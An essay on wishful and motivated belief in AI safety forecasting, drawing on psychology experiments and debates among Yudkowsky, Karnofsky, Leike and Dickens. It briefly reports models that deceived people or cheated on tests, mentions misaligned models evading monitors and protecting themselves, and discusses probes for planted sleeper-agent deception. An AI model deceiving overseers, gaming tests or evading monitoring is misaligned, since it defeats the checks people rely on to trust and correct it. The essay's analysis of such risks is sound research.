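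The effect disappeared when a pattern could mean winning money, so Engelmann and colleagues conclude that negative emotions are an important cause. Larger payments for accuracy reduced the bias only when a participant could make the pattern less ambiguous by trying harder. If the same holds for safety techniques, strong incentives to be right will help most with questions that more work can answer, such as whether a filter blocks a known list of attacks, and least with questions that no available test can settle, such as how a method will perform on systems far more capable than today's.

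### How a wish affects the handling of evidence

A person can reach a wishful estimate without misreading any evidence, by avoiding evidence that might be unwelcome. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) cites findings that far more investors check their portfolios online on days when the market is up than when it is down, and that some participants in experiments paid to avoid learning their exact IQ score. An AI company could similarly avoid seeing a bad result by putting off a test in which outsiders try to break its safeguards.

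People also treat the evidence they do see unequally. In two studies that Bénabou describes, experimenters repeatedly gave people true information about how their IQ ranked against others', and compared the changes in their estimates of their rank with the changes Bayes' rule required. People changed their estimates too little after bad news and came closer to the right amount after good news. The difference disappeared when the experimenters assigned the ranks at random, so that they no longer reflected anyone's intelligence.

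A small amount of evidence can make wishful belief easier. In an experiment that Krizan and Windschitl review, people stood to win $15 if a certain competitor won a ten-round contest. The prize did not raise their estimate of that competitor's chances until they learned the competitor had won the first round. An encouraging early demonstration of a safety technique might have a similar effect, by giving people who want the technique to succeed some evidence to cite.

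Wanting a conclusion also affects when people stop looking. In a distinction that Windschitl and colleagues mention in their 2010 paper, people ask of a welcome conclusion whether they *can* believe it and of an unwelcome one whether they *must*. The first standard is easier to meet, so the search for evidence ends sooner. Suppose that an unsafe system has a 30% chance of passing a certain test by luck. A team that accepts the first pass, but runs the test again after a failure, up to three times in all, will pass such a system with probability

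> 1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66

The false-pass rate has more than doubled, even though every run was done honestly. A critic who keeps testing until something fails makes the same mistake in reverse. If a safe system has a 30% chance of failing each run by luck, the critic has a 66% chance of seeing at least one failure in three runs.

If the evidence is still evenly balanced when the forecaster stops searching, she has to guess, and she tends to guess the outcome she prefers, as happened with the matched toy cars. Small biases at each of these points can produce a large one in the final estimate, and she may not notice any of them.

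### A model of wishful belief

*Wishful Thinking* (Caplin and Leahy, 2019) models belief as a compromise between comfort and evidence. A hopeful belief makes a person feel better now, because people enjoy looking forward to good outcomes and dread bad ones. But the further a belief departs from the evidence, the harder it is to hold.

Take a technique that will either work or fail. Let p be the chance of success that the evidence supports, q the chance that a person comes to believe in, and G how much better success would be for that person than failure. In the model the person settles on the q that maximises

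> q × G − (1/θ) × [q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))]

The first term is the pleasure of anticipating success. The expression in square brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when q equals p and grows as they move apart. The number θ (theta) measures how easily the person can bend their beliefs. At the maximum, a slightly higher q would add as much to the cost as to the pleasure, so

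> G = (1/θ) × [ln(q/(1 − q)) − ln(p/(1 − p))]

which rearranges to

> believed odds = odds on the evidence × e^(θG)

Suppose the evidence gives a technique a 20% chance, which is odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and suppose θG is 1.5. Since e^1.5 is about 4.48, the believed odds are 0.25 × 4.48 = 1.12, and the believed probability is 1.12/2.12, or about 53%. The person now thinks the technique will probably work. With θ = 1 and G = 1.5, the figures below show why the belief stops there:

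| Believed chance of success | Pleasure of anticipation | Cost of departing from the evidence | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 53% | 0.79 | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| 90% | 1.35 | 1.15 | 0.20 |

Believing the chance is 90% would be more pleasant, but that belief is so hard to reconcile with the evidence that the person would be worse off than with an honest estimate of 20%.

Under Bayes' rule, needing a technique normally doesn't change the odds that it will work. This person instead multiplies those odds by 4.48, as if the need were a test result 4.48 times as common among techniques that work as among those that fail.

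With the same θG, a 1% chance becomes about 4%, a 95% chance becomes about 99%, and an impossible outcome stays impossible. The largest shift is from about 32% to 68%. Under this model, people will misjudge a technique most when its real prospects are uncertain but somewhat poor, and will be nearly right about hopeless and near-certain techniques.

Wishful belief can also change what people do. In one of Caplin and Leahy's examples, a person can do a job now at a cost of 1 or put it off. Later, the job will cost 0.5 if they are free and 2 if they are busy. The two cases are equally likely, so waiting costs 1.25 on average and the person should act now. With θG at 1.5, however, the person believes the chance of being free is 82%, expects waiting to cost only 0.77, and puts the job off. A developer who overestimates the chance of fixing a safety problem easily after release may postpone the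 repair for the same reason.

The 1.5 in these calculations is only an illustration, and nobody has measured θ or G for people who judge safety techniques. The model also has an important omission: the person in it never weighs the damage that acting on a false belief might do. And it applies to probabilities, which hardly moved in the card experiments. That result isn't decisive against the model, because G is very small when only a dollar is at stake, and Caplin and Leahy note that people have little room to deceive themselves about a coin they know to be fair. The experiments on fear fit the model better, because their effects were larger where the evidence was ambiguous.

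### Why denial can spread through a group

Other people's beliefs can make bad news easier or harder to accept. Bénabou shows this with a model of a group working on a joint project. The members' present happiness depends partly on how they expect the project to turn out, and when bad news arrives, each member can accept it or put it out of mind.

In a simplified case with invented numbers, a company's plan to release a new AI system relies on a safety technique. If everyone on the team carries on with the plan, each member gains 1 if the technique is sound and loses 1 if it is flawed. Each member's own work accounts for 40% of her result and her colleagues' work for the other 60%. The team then learns that the technique is flawed.

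- If her colleagues accept the news, they stop work. She can accept it too and expect a result of 0.
- If her colleagues ignore the news, they carry on. If she accepts it, she has to expect a loss of 0.6.
- If she convinces herself that the technique is sound, she expects a gain of 1, whatever her colleagues do.

Denial improves what she has to look forward to by 1 if her colleagues are realistic and by 1.6 if they are in denial. It also keeps her working on a flawed plan, which does her the same harm in either case. Suppose that harm is 0.5, made up of 0.1 in effort and 0.4 in eventual losses. If her expectations matter 0.4 times as much to her as the final result, the benefit of denial is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 among realists, which is less than the harm, and 0.4 × 1.6 = 0.64 among colleagues in denial, which is more. She therefore faces the facts only if her colleagues do. A team can stay realistic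 or stay in denial, because each member has a reason to think as the others do.

This happens only when the others' denial does harm. If carrying on with a disappointing project still does some good, colleagues who ignore the bad news improve her prospects, and she has less reason to deny it herself. A team that stays too hopeful about a mediocre monitoring tool may still produce a useful one. If the same team is too hopeful about a release whose safeguards don't work, each member has more to fear from the truth and more reason to avoid it. Bénabou makes a similar point about new companies, where optimism that helps at the start becomes dangerous once the stakes are high.

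He expects collective denial most often where a new and complex technology is usually profitable but has a small chance of ending in disaster, and where members can't easily leave. Advanced AI development fits the first condition well. In his model, beliefs also spread mainly downwards, because a manager's decisions affect the staff more than the staff's decisions affect the manager.

Bénabou wrote that nobody had yet formally studied this kind of motivated belief across a whole firm, so the support for his model comes from experiments on individuals, official inquiries and case studies. Evidence from the 2008 financial crisis helps to distinguish denial from deceit. Mid-level managers who worked with mortgage-backed securities were more likely to buy a house at the peak of the market than property lawyers or financial analysts who covered other industries. If these managers had known they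 were selling bad mortgages, they would hardly have put their own savings into houses.

### Motivated pessimism

Desire can also lower an estimate. A forecaster who expects to learn the result may want to avoid being disappointed or badly wrong, and Krizan and Windschitl suggest that this counteracts the wish to think a good outcome likely. In one early experiment they describe, people judged what bags contained and earned money if a bag had the right contents. Some people consistently overestimated the chance that a bag would earn them money, and others consistently underestimated it. The pessimism was most visible when the experimenter also paid for accuracy.

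Krizan and Windschitl ran a quiz contest in which the same people made both errors. Participants estimated a teammate's chances of beating an opponent in each of 20 categories, knowing they would earn more if the teammate won. They were too optimistic about easy subjects, such as fast-food chains, and too pessimistic about hard ones, such as baroque music. A plausible explanation is that they thought mostly about how the teammate would do and forgot that the opponent faced the same questions. People who worry about AI could make a similar mistake by focusing on how hard it is to build a reliable monitor and forgetting that evading one may also be hard for a misaligned model.

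Caplin and Leahy's formula also describes pessimism when θG is negative. When θG is −1.5, a technique with a 20% chance seems to have about a 5% chance, and one with an 80% chance seems to have about 47%. Caplin and Leahy point out that reversing the sign of θ gives a method that the economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent developed for planning when one's model of the world may be wrong. It is reasonable to prepare for a worse case than the evidence suggests, but it is a mistake to report the figure used for preparation as one's estimate of what will happen.

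The harm an error would do can push people's estimates in the same direction. Park and colleagues cite research in which forecasts became more pessimistic when too much optimism would do more harm than too much pessimism. A safety evaluator who would take the blame for a disaster, but not for an unnecessary delay, is in this position. A high risk estimate protects her whether or not the evidence supports it.

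Bénabou also considers a group whose members are all overly pessimistic because they hate disappointment. He thinks this is less common, and he expects hope to outweigh the fear of disappointment when the wait for the result is long, because people then have more time to enjoy the hope. If he is right, forecasts about distant safety problems should be more prone to wishful belief than forecasts about near ones, and the fear of disappointment should matter more as the result gets closer.

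A researcher who has argued for years that a technique will fail may be motivated to keep believing that, even after seeing good evidence that it works. The evidence is good news for the world, but it also reflects badly on his judgement, and the IQ experiments show how people resist bad news about themselves. Massey and colleagues cite research on forecasters who convinced themselves after a failed prediction that they had been "almost right". Caplin and Leahy describe a racetrack study in which people who had just bet on a horse gave it better odds than people waiting to bet gave theirs. A public warning is also a kind of bet, but so is a public promise that a technique will work, and the person who made the promise has just as much reason to defend it.

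None of these experiments tested people with a reputation for warning, and such people may have started warning because the evidence convinced them.

### Do these results apply to safety researchers?

The football fans stayed too optimistic even though they saw results every week. A researcher who forecasts whether a method will align systems more capable than any human may wait years for an answer. Krizan and Windschitl also argue that people restrain their wishful thinking when they know that someone can check their predictions against what happens. A forecast with no date, or a claim that a technique "helps", is hard to check, so it gives them little reason for restraint.

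The evidence about safety techniques is also often ambiguous. A technique may work on today's models in most tests and fail in some, and reasonable people can disagree about what this implies for later models. Preferences had the most influence under these conditions in the car races, the football predictions and the experiments with threatening patterns. The stakes are also far higher than a small electric shock. That probably strengthens the wish for good news, but it also gives people a stronger reason to get the answer right. No experiment shows which effect would be larger when people believe that millions of lives are at risk.

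Other differences suggest that safety researchers are less biased than the participants in the experiments. Many researchers state their views as probabilities, and preferences distorted probabilities less than yes-or-no predictions. Some of the researchers' optimism may also be a reasonable forecast of their own work. The experiments ruled out this explanation by using outcomes that the participants could not affect.

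Most of the participants were students, online workers or sports fans, and experts might be less biased. Field studies of professionals give some reason to doubt this. Bénabou describes research on fund managers who traded more actively after a year of good results, as if their confidence had grown, but did not cut back after a bad one. Caplin and Leahy cite a survey of Japanese firms in which exporters tended to expect a weaker yen and importers a stronger one, each the outcome that would help them. These studies didn't use random assignment, so they can't rule out other explanations as firmly as the experiments can.

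None of the experiments used safety researchers, but one could. An experimenter could give researchers the same inconclusive report on two techniques and randomly assign each researcher a grant to develop one of them. Half would then say whether each technique will work, and half would give a probability. If researchers rated a technique higher when their own grant depended on it, the difference would measure the effect of wanting it to work. To test for motivated pessimism, the experimenter could randomly assign some researchers to publish a warning about a technique, then show everyone new evidence in its favour and see whether those who published the warning changed their estimates less.

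## Plans that assume what they need to be true

In most of those experiments, people leaned towards the outcome they wanted without noticing. Wishful belief can also enter a plan openly, as a stated assumption. Someone finds that a plan for making AI safe works only if a doubtful claim is true, and reasons, "If this is false, we are lost whatever we do, so let us assume it is true." This may be a good reason to work on the plan, but it is no reason to think the claim is true. The argument can still sound realistic because it admits that the claim is doubtful.

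### Yudkowsky's objections

In April 2022 Yudkowsky published an essay arguing that humanity would almost certainly fail to align AI. He advised people to "die with dignity", meaning that they should keep improving the odds of survival without pretending that the odds were good. The essay appeared on April Fool's Day, but Ladish (2022), in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, thought most of it was serious, having heard Yudkowsky say nearly all of it at other times. In Yudkowsky's essay, an imaginary reader proposes to act as if their clever scheme will work, since otherwise everyone is dead anyway, and Yudkowsky tells the reader not to.

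One of his objections is that people who reason this way do it again and again. They assume away one unpleasant fact, meet another, and say once more that if it were true they would be doomed, so they may as well assume it isn't. Usually nobody keeps count. Suppose a plan needs five independent assumptions, each with a 30% chance of being true. The chance that all five are true is

> 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 ≈ 0.0024

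or about 0.24%. Each assumption may have looked like a tolerable gamble when the planner made it, but the plan now fits a world that has about one chance in 400 of being the real one. Yudkowsky thinks that if it ever made sense to stake everything on an improbable assumption, a person could do it only once.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions being independent. Suppose instead that there is a 25% chance that alignment is easy in some general way, and that each assumption has a 90% chance of being true if it is easy and a 10% chance if it is not. Each assumption still has a 30% chance of being true on its own (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1). But the chance that all five are true is now 0.25 × 0.9⁵ + 0.75 × 0.1⁵, or about 15%, which is about sixty times the chance if they were independent. So a planner with several optimistic assumptions can answer Yudkowsky by showing that they have a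 common cause, though a planner who never counted the assumptions is unlikely to have checked for one.

Yudkowsky expects that if humanity survives, it will be because something turned out easier than anyone had predicted, and people who had been honest about their situation were ready to use it. But some good surprise is much more likely than the particular one a plan depends on. With invented numbers, if alignment could turn out easier than it looks in 20 independent ways, each with a 2% chance, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. A researcher who relies entirely on one of them has a 2% chance of being right, and may be poorly prepared to use any of the other 19.

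He also discounts first impressions heavily. He compares alignment to rocketry and computer security, where unforeseen problems ruin most designs. He thinks that in such a field, a scheme that seems certain to work even to him might have a 50% chance in practice, and one that seems to have a 40% chance has none. Some discount is reasonable if unforeseen problems outnumber unforeseen strokes of luck, as he believes. But he gives no record of schemes that looked 40% likely to work and never did, so the size of the discount is a guess. A pessimist could use the same rule to dismiss any proposal that looks promising but not certain.

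He also objects that these schemes are often harmful. Someone who answers every criticism with "otherwise we're doomed anyway" has no way to reject a bad plan, and a bad plan can take money and talent from better ones.

### Nine wrong forecasts

Raymond Arnold (2024), in *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and "Cope"*, watched people make such assumptions aloud. While testing a workshop on planning, he gave participants levels of the puzzle game Baba Is You. Players normally learn how a level works by moving things around in it, but Arnold asked participants to write out a complete solution before moving anything, with a probability for each step, and to aim to get it right on the first try.

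Three junior alignment researchers did this in separate sessions. Each studied a level for a while and decided that it looked impossible unless some questionable assumption was true. They gave that assumption about a 70% chance, carried out the plan, and found that the assumption was false. Each then chose a new assumption, one they would have thought unlikely if the level had not seemed impossible without it, and gave that about 70% too. Each researcher went through three rounds, and all nine forecasts were wrong. Only one participant lowered an estimate, to 60%. Arnold's girlfriend ran a similar exercise with another group and got similar results.

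If 70% had been right and the forecasts independent, nine failures in a row would happen about once in 50,000 tries (0.3⁹). The forecasts were not independent, because each person made three about the same level. But even with one forecast per person, three failures would have only a 2.7% chance, so the estimates were almost certainly too high. The results are still consistent with such assumptions sometimes being true, because with a real success rate of 20%, nine independent attempts would all fail about 13% of the time.

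Arnold later ran the exercise with a mixture of younger and more experienced AI safety people, several of them rather pessimistic, and thought this group did better overall. One person solved the level on the first try. Another failed, but had estimated a suitably low chance of success. A third, whom Arnold calls Bob, made three attempts and gave each about a 50% chance. Bob had expected to be surprised, but still made unforeseen kinds of mistakes and came away unsure whether long-term planning works at all.

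The groups were tiny and had no controls, so nobody can tell whether the second group did better because of its experience, its pessimism or the levels it played. Arnold points out that puzzle designers deliberately make their levels odd, so wrong guesses are more likely than in ordinary research. Designers also guarantee a solution and give clear feedback, which makes puzzles easier than research. The nine forecasts could reflect general overconfidence in an unfamiliar game. The best evidence of wishful belief is that the participants said they wouldn't normally have thought the assumption likely. An experimenter could test for wishful belief by asking some people how likely a rule is before they see a level that seems to need it, and asking others afterwards.

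### When needing an assumption makes it more likely

The participants had a partial excuse, because a puzzle level has a solution. If every other route really is closed, the doubtful assumption must be true. In this special case, needing an assumption is evidence for it, and the strength of that evidence can be calculated with Bayes' rule.

Suppose a player gives an assumption A a 10% chance before thinking about whether the level needs it. If A is true, the level has a 90% chance of being solvable. If A is false, the level is solvable only by some other route, and the player gives that a chance of r. Since the player knows that the level is solvable,

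> P(A given solvable) = (0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × r)

| Is a solution certain to exist? | Chance of another route (r) | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5% | 67% |
| Yes | 40% | 20% |
| Nobody knows | any | 10% |

With r at 5%, the probability of A is close to the 70% that the researchers gave, so they may have reasoned correctly from too low an estimate of r. Finding one possible route through a puzzle doesn't show that there are no others. If r, the chance that a route they haven't imagined would work, is 40%, the probability of A rises only to 20%.

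Their first failure was evidence about r. If a level is certainly solvable and A turns out to be false, there must be another route, which the player had thought very unlikely. Suppose she had thought r was equally likely to be 5% or 40%. A single failure makes 40% eight times as probable as 5%, so she should now be 89% sure that r is 40%. A player who says 70% again on the second and third attempts has ignored this evidence.

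In the puzzle, a solution is guaranteed, so finding that everything depends on A is a reason to believe A. Nobody has guaranteed that companies can align powerful AI in time, so a planner who finds that her plan needs A has no new fact to put into Bayes' rule, and her probability for A should stay at 10%. Suppose she gives success a 90% chance if A is true and a 5% chance, by other routes, if it is false. Her estimate of success should then be 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 13.5%, so finding that her plan depends on A is a reason to expect failure.

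Some researchers think that alignment has a solution, by which they usually mean one that people could find with enough time. If a planner uses their view as the guarantee, the other routes include everything that anyone might invent over the next century, so r could easily be 90%. The formula then gives exactly 10% again.

A related argument is common in science. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, prove that under fairly weak conditions, scientists' failure to find an alternative to a theory makes the theory more probable. The failure suggests that few alternatives exist, and a theory with few rivals is more likely to be right. On the Oxford University Press blog, Dawid and colleagues give the example of the Higgs particle. Physicists were fairly sure it existed from the mid-1980s because they saw no other way to make particle physics consistent, and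 experiments at CERN eventually found it.

The argument can also be very weak. Dawid and colleagues point out that scientists may fail to find an alternative because the problem is too hard for them, and the failure may support that explanation more than it supports the theory. A further problem for safety plans is that there may be none that works in time, so ruling out the others does not make the last one more likely to succeed. Ruling out rival theories in particle physics does support whichever theory is left, because some theory of how particles behave must be right.

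### Putting effort where it could matter

A person can reject the bad inference and still have good reason to work on an unlikely plan. In the card game Magic: The Gathering, a player who is losing badly looks for cards that could still win the game, called outs, and plays as if one will turn up. If none does, the player would have lost anyway. Ladish recommends this attitude to people who think humanity is losing.

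To reason this way, a person multiplies the chance of each kind of world by what they could achieve in it. Suppose there is a 20% chance that alignment is easy and an 80% chance that it is hard. One project would raise the chance of success by 10 percentage points if alignment is easy, and another would raise it by 1 point if alignment is hard. Neither project would help in the other case.

> project for the easy world: 0.2 × 10 = 2 points
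>
> project for the hard world: 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 points

The project for the easy world is better, even though alignment is probably hard. The calculation works only if the 20% chance that alignment is easy is an honest estimate. If the other project could add 3 points in the hard world, its expected value would be 2.4 points, compared with 2 for the easy-world project, and it would be the better choice. But someone who had come to believe that alignment was 70% likely to be easy would value the easy-world project at 7 points and the other at 0.9, and would choose the wrong one.

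A project is also only as valuable as the difference it makes. If things would go well 95% of the time without any help in a world where AI safety is easy, no project can raise the chance of a good outcome there by more than 5 percentage points. Work matters most in worlds where success is possible but far from assured, and these are not always the most comfortable ones to imagine.

A project meant for one world can also do harm in the other. Suppose the project for the easy world encourages a company to release a system sooner, which lowers the chance of survival in the hard world by 3 percentage points. The project is now worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 3 = −0.4 points. Ignoring that loss because "in the hard world we're doomed anyway" is correct only if the chance of survival there was already zero.

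In the comments on Ladish's essay, readers objected that a card player can often work out which cards would win, whereas nobody knows all the ways AI might go well. People who play to the outs they can think of may ruin others they haven't noticed. One out may be that the next few turns are less bad than the player fears, in which case ordinary careful play is best.

Ladish had already warned against betting on one unlikely scheme, and advised people who have no realistic path to success to spend their time looking for one. But he thinks it is legitimate to work on one necessary part of a plan even if the other parts will probably not be ready in time. For example, if most successful plans would need a way to detect deception in AI models, work on detection is useful whichever plan turns out to be best. Ladish worries more about people who don't look for plans at all. A leading alignment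 researcher had told him that Yudkowsky's constant predictions of failure had hurt their motivation.

Scientists can be right to work on a theory that the evidence does not favour. *Pursuit and Inquisitive Reasons* (Fleisher, 2022) gives an example from medicine. In 1980, doctors agreed that excess acid caused peptic ulcers, and a landmark study had suggested that bacteria could not survive in the stomach. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren nevertheless investigated whether bacteria caused many ulcers. Bacteria did, and the two men won a Nobel Prize. Fleisher argues that a theory can deserve work for reasons that barely raise its probability. For instance, if a theory is easy to test, researchers will learn something whether it passes or fails. By that standard, an unlikely assumption about AI deserves research if the research would be informative, regardless of how much anyone needs the assumption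 to be true. But the ulcer case is a favourable example because the theory turned out to be right, and Fleisher notes that most testable theories are false.

### Working assumptions and beliefs

A working assumption is something a person plans around without believing it more than the evidence allows. The philosopher Michael Bratman calls this attitude acceptance, and his *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context* (1992) argues that people can reasonably take something for granted in one setting and not in another. Paglieri's *Acceptance as Conditional Disposition* quotes two of Bratman's examples. In the first, someone planning building work decides whether to do the whole job at once by assuming that every contractor will charge the top of the estimated range, but would reason differently if offered a bet on the actual cost. In the second, a soldier writes in a morning letter that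 he doubts he will survive the day, then plans his tour of the battlefield on the assumption that he will.

According to Soter, in *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief*, people can choose to accept a claim for practical or moral reasons, and can limit their acceptance to one context. Belief responds to evidence, and people can't simply choose it. A lawyer may accept that her client is innocent while she argues the case, even if she believes he is guilty. Paglieri defends a different notion of acceptance, but doubts that acceptance in Bratman's sense is a basic attitude alongside belief. He thinks the person planning the building work simply believes that high costs are possible and wants to avoid ruin. The dispute matters little for safety plans, because on either account the planning doesn't change that person's estimate of the cost.

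A soldier who plans his afternoon assuming he will live to see it reasons much like someone who says "if this is false we are lost anyway". The assumption is safe there because his plans do no harm if he is dead by then, but he would be foolish to rely on it when deciding whether to wear a helmet. Similarly, a safety team can assume that its monitoring system works while designing the next experiment on it, since the experiment may reveal that it doesn't. If the team assumes the same when deciding whether to give an AI agent access to the internet, being wrong could be disastrous.

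Working assumptions can turn into beliefs without anyone deciding to believe them. Suppose a team needs a figure for its plans and writes in January, "We will assume that the monitor catches 95% of sabotage attempts." In June somebody copies the sentence into a release document without the words "We will assume that". Nobody has tested the monitor, but readers will take the 95% for a test result.

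Soter argues that acceptance takes continuing effort, because people have to notice whenever their real belief would normally guide them and override it. When they are tired or distracted, they are likely to fall back on that belief. This would protect the builder and the lawyer from coming to believe their own assumptions, so if researchers do come to believe theirs, the cause is probably something else. A researcher who has worked within an assumption for years may have few colleagues who doubt it and a reputation that depends on it, and may badly want it to be true.

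An estimate that rises without new evidence is a warning sign, but people will notice the rise only if they wrote down the original figure. Writing it down also lets them grade the estimate later with a scoring rule. Another warning sign is answering a counterargument by describing how terrible it would be if it were right.

### Karnofsky's "success without dignity"

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, replied to Yudkowsky in 2023 by arguing for "success without dignity". He thought humanity had more than a 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the AI safety field hardly grew and made no surprising discoveries. In his scenario, the first AIs with roughly human abilities are fairly easy to align, perhaps because they have learned from human writing what it means to do what a supervisor hopes for. Simple precautions, such as training some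 AIs to point out dangers in others, might be enough at that stage. Aligned AIs would then greatly outnumber misaligned ones and could work on better alignment methods, help convince governments of the danger, or find and repair security holes.

This requires luck at several points, and Karnofsky says so. He grants that many people will call the picture vague and wishful, and that they may be right. But he does not argue that the luck will come because people need it. His argument is that a takeover is a fairly specific event and that nobody has shown it to be almost certain. He considers three main objections:

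- AI may become much more powerful than its supervisors too quickly for them to practise on human-level systems.
- Even human-level AI may come with dangerous ambitions.
- A few misaligned AIs may be able to cause a catastrophe despite the larger number of aligned ones.

He thinks each has less than a 50% chance of being right. If each had exactly a 50% chance and they were independent, all three would be wrong 12.5% of the time. So his figure of more than 10% is consistent with his doubts, as long as few other things can go wrong.

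Karnofsky's starting point is easier to dispute. He treats "luck could be enough" as the default view and puts the burden of proof on those who disagree. Yudkowsky assumes by default that a difficult and unprecedented project will fail. Neither default is evidence, and much of the gap between their estimates may come from which one they chose.

Karnofsky thought it favourable that in 2023 developers trained the best models mainly to predict text and used little reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. As he expected, this condition has since worsened. Leike writes in *Alignment is not solved* that reinforcement learning became much more important, and that several early models trained heavily with it deceived people or cheated on tests, although he reports that later models behaved much better.

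Karnofsky also suspects some pessimists of motivated reasoning. People who think only a miracle can save humanity often conclude that only brilliant research is worth supporting. He suggests this conclusion suits those who would rather do research than deal with regulators and public relations. Even if he is right about their motives, their estimate of the danger could still be correct.

### Having AI systems do the alignment research

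AI companies also hope to have AI systems do much of the alignment research. Leike says that nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligence and that it may be extremely difficult, but he thinks people need only build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it well. Alignment researchers could read and understand the model's work, because it would be in their own field and at their own level. He argues that if humans are able to find a way to align superintelligence, such a model could find it too. This is a better argument than saying that AI will solve the problem because humans can't solve it in time, which would be a clear case of wishful belief.

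Leike supports this with evidence about how much research models already do. During 2025, Anthropic's model Claude came to write almost all of his colleagues' research code and do most of their reading of model transcripts. In an informal poll, alignment managers there said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. This is good evidence that models can take over much of a researcher's daily work, but much weaker evidence that the work will lead to a way of aligning superintelligence, since a model at human level might fail for the same reasons humans have. Leike also warns that automated research may speed up AI capabilities and leave little time to use the results.

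Some of the work may be hard to hand over to models. Leike's team made little progress in 2025 on supervising tasks that have no clear right answer, and he counts all alignment research as such a task. He suggests starting with areas where researchers can measure progress, and having models try many ideas and replicate the most interesting findings. A reader of his essay replied that replication may not catch the important mistakes. Human science corrects itself because separate groups make different errors, whereas copies of one model may all make the same ones. Suppose each of three reviewers misses a certain flaw 20% of the time. All three miss it 0.8% of the time if their errors are independent, but 20% of the time if they are copies that always make the same errors.

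In *Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous*, Dickens (2025) argues that the plan is bad whatever the details. The companies face a problem of unknown difficulty, intend to solve it with a method nobody has used before, and would cause a catastrophe if they failed. He compares them to a space agency that wants to land on the moon before anyone has invented metalworking. The agency builds its rockets from wood and reports good progress because it has switched from maple to oak. Improvements in today's models may likewise be real without leading to what a superintelligence would require.

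Dickens also writes that if you don't know how hard a problem is, it is harder than you think. This can't be right as a general rule, because it would also apply to every corrected estimate, and people would have to keep revising upwards forever. If nobody knows how hard alignment is, it could also be easier than people expect. Dickens's case is strongest on the stakes, because a company that misjudges the difficulty may not get a second chance. Using AI for alignment research is also less novel than he suggests, since models now do so much of the routine research, but nobody has yet had to rely on alignment research that humans can't check.

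Whether the plan to automate alignment research works depends largely on whether models become good enough to do the research before they become too dangerous to trust with it. *Could we automate AI alignment research*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes "hard worlds" in which more capable models are much more likely to deceive people and protect themselves. Alignment then gets harder so quickly that research can keep up only if people limit progress in capabilities. Carlsmith argued in an earlier essay that people should try extremely hard to use AI labour on alignment, and *Can we safely automate alignment research* examines in detail whether this can be done safely. Someone can agree that the attempt is worth making and still doubt that it will be safe.

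The best defence of the plan, according to Dickens, is that it may well fail and kill everyone, but if one company refuses to follow it, another will build superintelligence with even worse methods. He thinks this defence is mistaken, but it lets a company adopt the plan as a working assumption without expecting it to succeed. He wants every company that publishes such a plan to call it frighteningly risky and support a global halt. As far as he knows, nobody has defended the plan this way while working directly on superintelligence or its alignment. He thinks this silence makes a halt less likely, because the public and governments don't learn how hard the companies think the problem is.

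## From a passed test to a claim of safety

Before a company hands alignment research to a model, as Leike hopes to do, it has to decide whether to trust the model, mostly by testing it. A test result describes how one system behaved on one set of tasks. By the time the result reaches a manager or the public, it has often become a claim that the system is safe, even though nobody who passed it on said anything false.

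Suppose a team develops a method it calls "honesty training" to produce a model that doesn't deceive its users. Nobody can measure honesty directly, so graders mark the model's answers to 1,000 questions as truthful or untruthful. After training, the share marked truthful rises from 70% to 95%, and the team reports that the model has become more honest.

| Step | Evidence it needs | What a wish can supply instead |
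|---|---|---|
| The team names the method after its goal | The method affects honesty and not only the wording of answers | The name itself |
| It picks a score to stand in for the goal | Models with higher scores also deceive people less elsewhere | Relief at having something to measure |
| The score rises | Greater honesty caused the rise | Less scrutiny, because the result is welcome |
| The team reports that the goal is nearer | The score will still track honesty in more capable models | The assumption that the rest of the way resembles the part already covered |

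Graders mark an answer truthful when it agrees with what they believe. A model would therefore score higher, without being more honest, if it learned more facts or learned to tell graders what they expect to hear. The team could check for honesty by adding questions that the graders get wrong and that the model answers correctly in other settings. An honest model would lose marks on those questions. If the model did lose marks, the team's claim would be both optimistic and well supported.

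### Names that assume success

The computer scientist Drew McDermott described the first of these steps in a critique of his own field, *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976). He complained of "wishful mnemonics", names that describe what a programmer hopes a piece of code does. A researcher who calls the main loop of his program UNDERSTAND has assumed what he ought to demonstrate, and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". McDermott's remedy was to call the loop G0034 and then try to convince somebody that G0034 carries out some part of understanding.

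The remedy works for safety techniques too. If the team renames honesty training "Procedure 12", readers will ask what it does. It leads graders to mark more answers as truthful.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell revived the idea 45 years later in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), applying it to benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare models. When models beat the human score on benchmarks such as the General Language Understanding Evaluation, headlines announced that computers were becoming better than people at reading. But the tests covered only narrow versions of the skills they were named after, and models could often pass by exploiting statistical patterns in the questions. Experts may know that these names are shorthand, but Mitchell argues that the shorthand can still shape their thinking without their noticing. This is plausible, though she supports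 it with examples rather than an experiment.

Mitchell also discusses what the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called the first-step fallacy, the assumption that any improvement lies on the path to the final goal. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. One of Mitchell's examples is the description of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, as a step toward general intelligence. That description has held up, since later language models now do much of the daily work of AI researchers. A critic who dismisses every first step will therefore be wrong about the ones that do lead toward the goal. Both optimists and critics need a reason to think that the next stage of the problem is like or unlike the last one.

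"Lie detector" is another name that can hide a gap in the evidence. Researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to separate deceptive answers from honest ones. In a comment on *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Garriga-Alonso calls probes "incredibly successful" at detecting deception in "sleeper agents", models that researchers trained to misbehave in response to a trigger. This is real evidence about planted deception, but to justify the name, a probe would also have to detect deception that nobody planted, in models trained differently.

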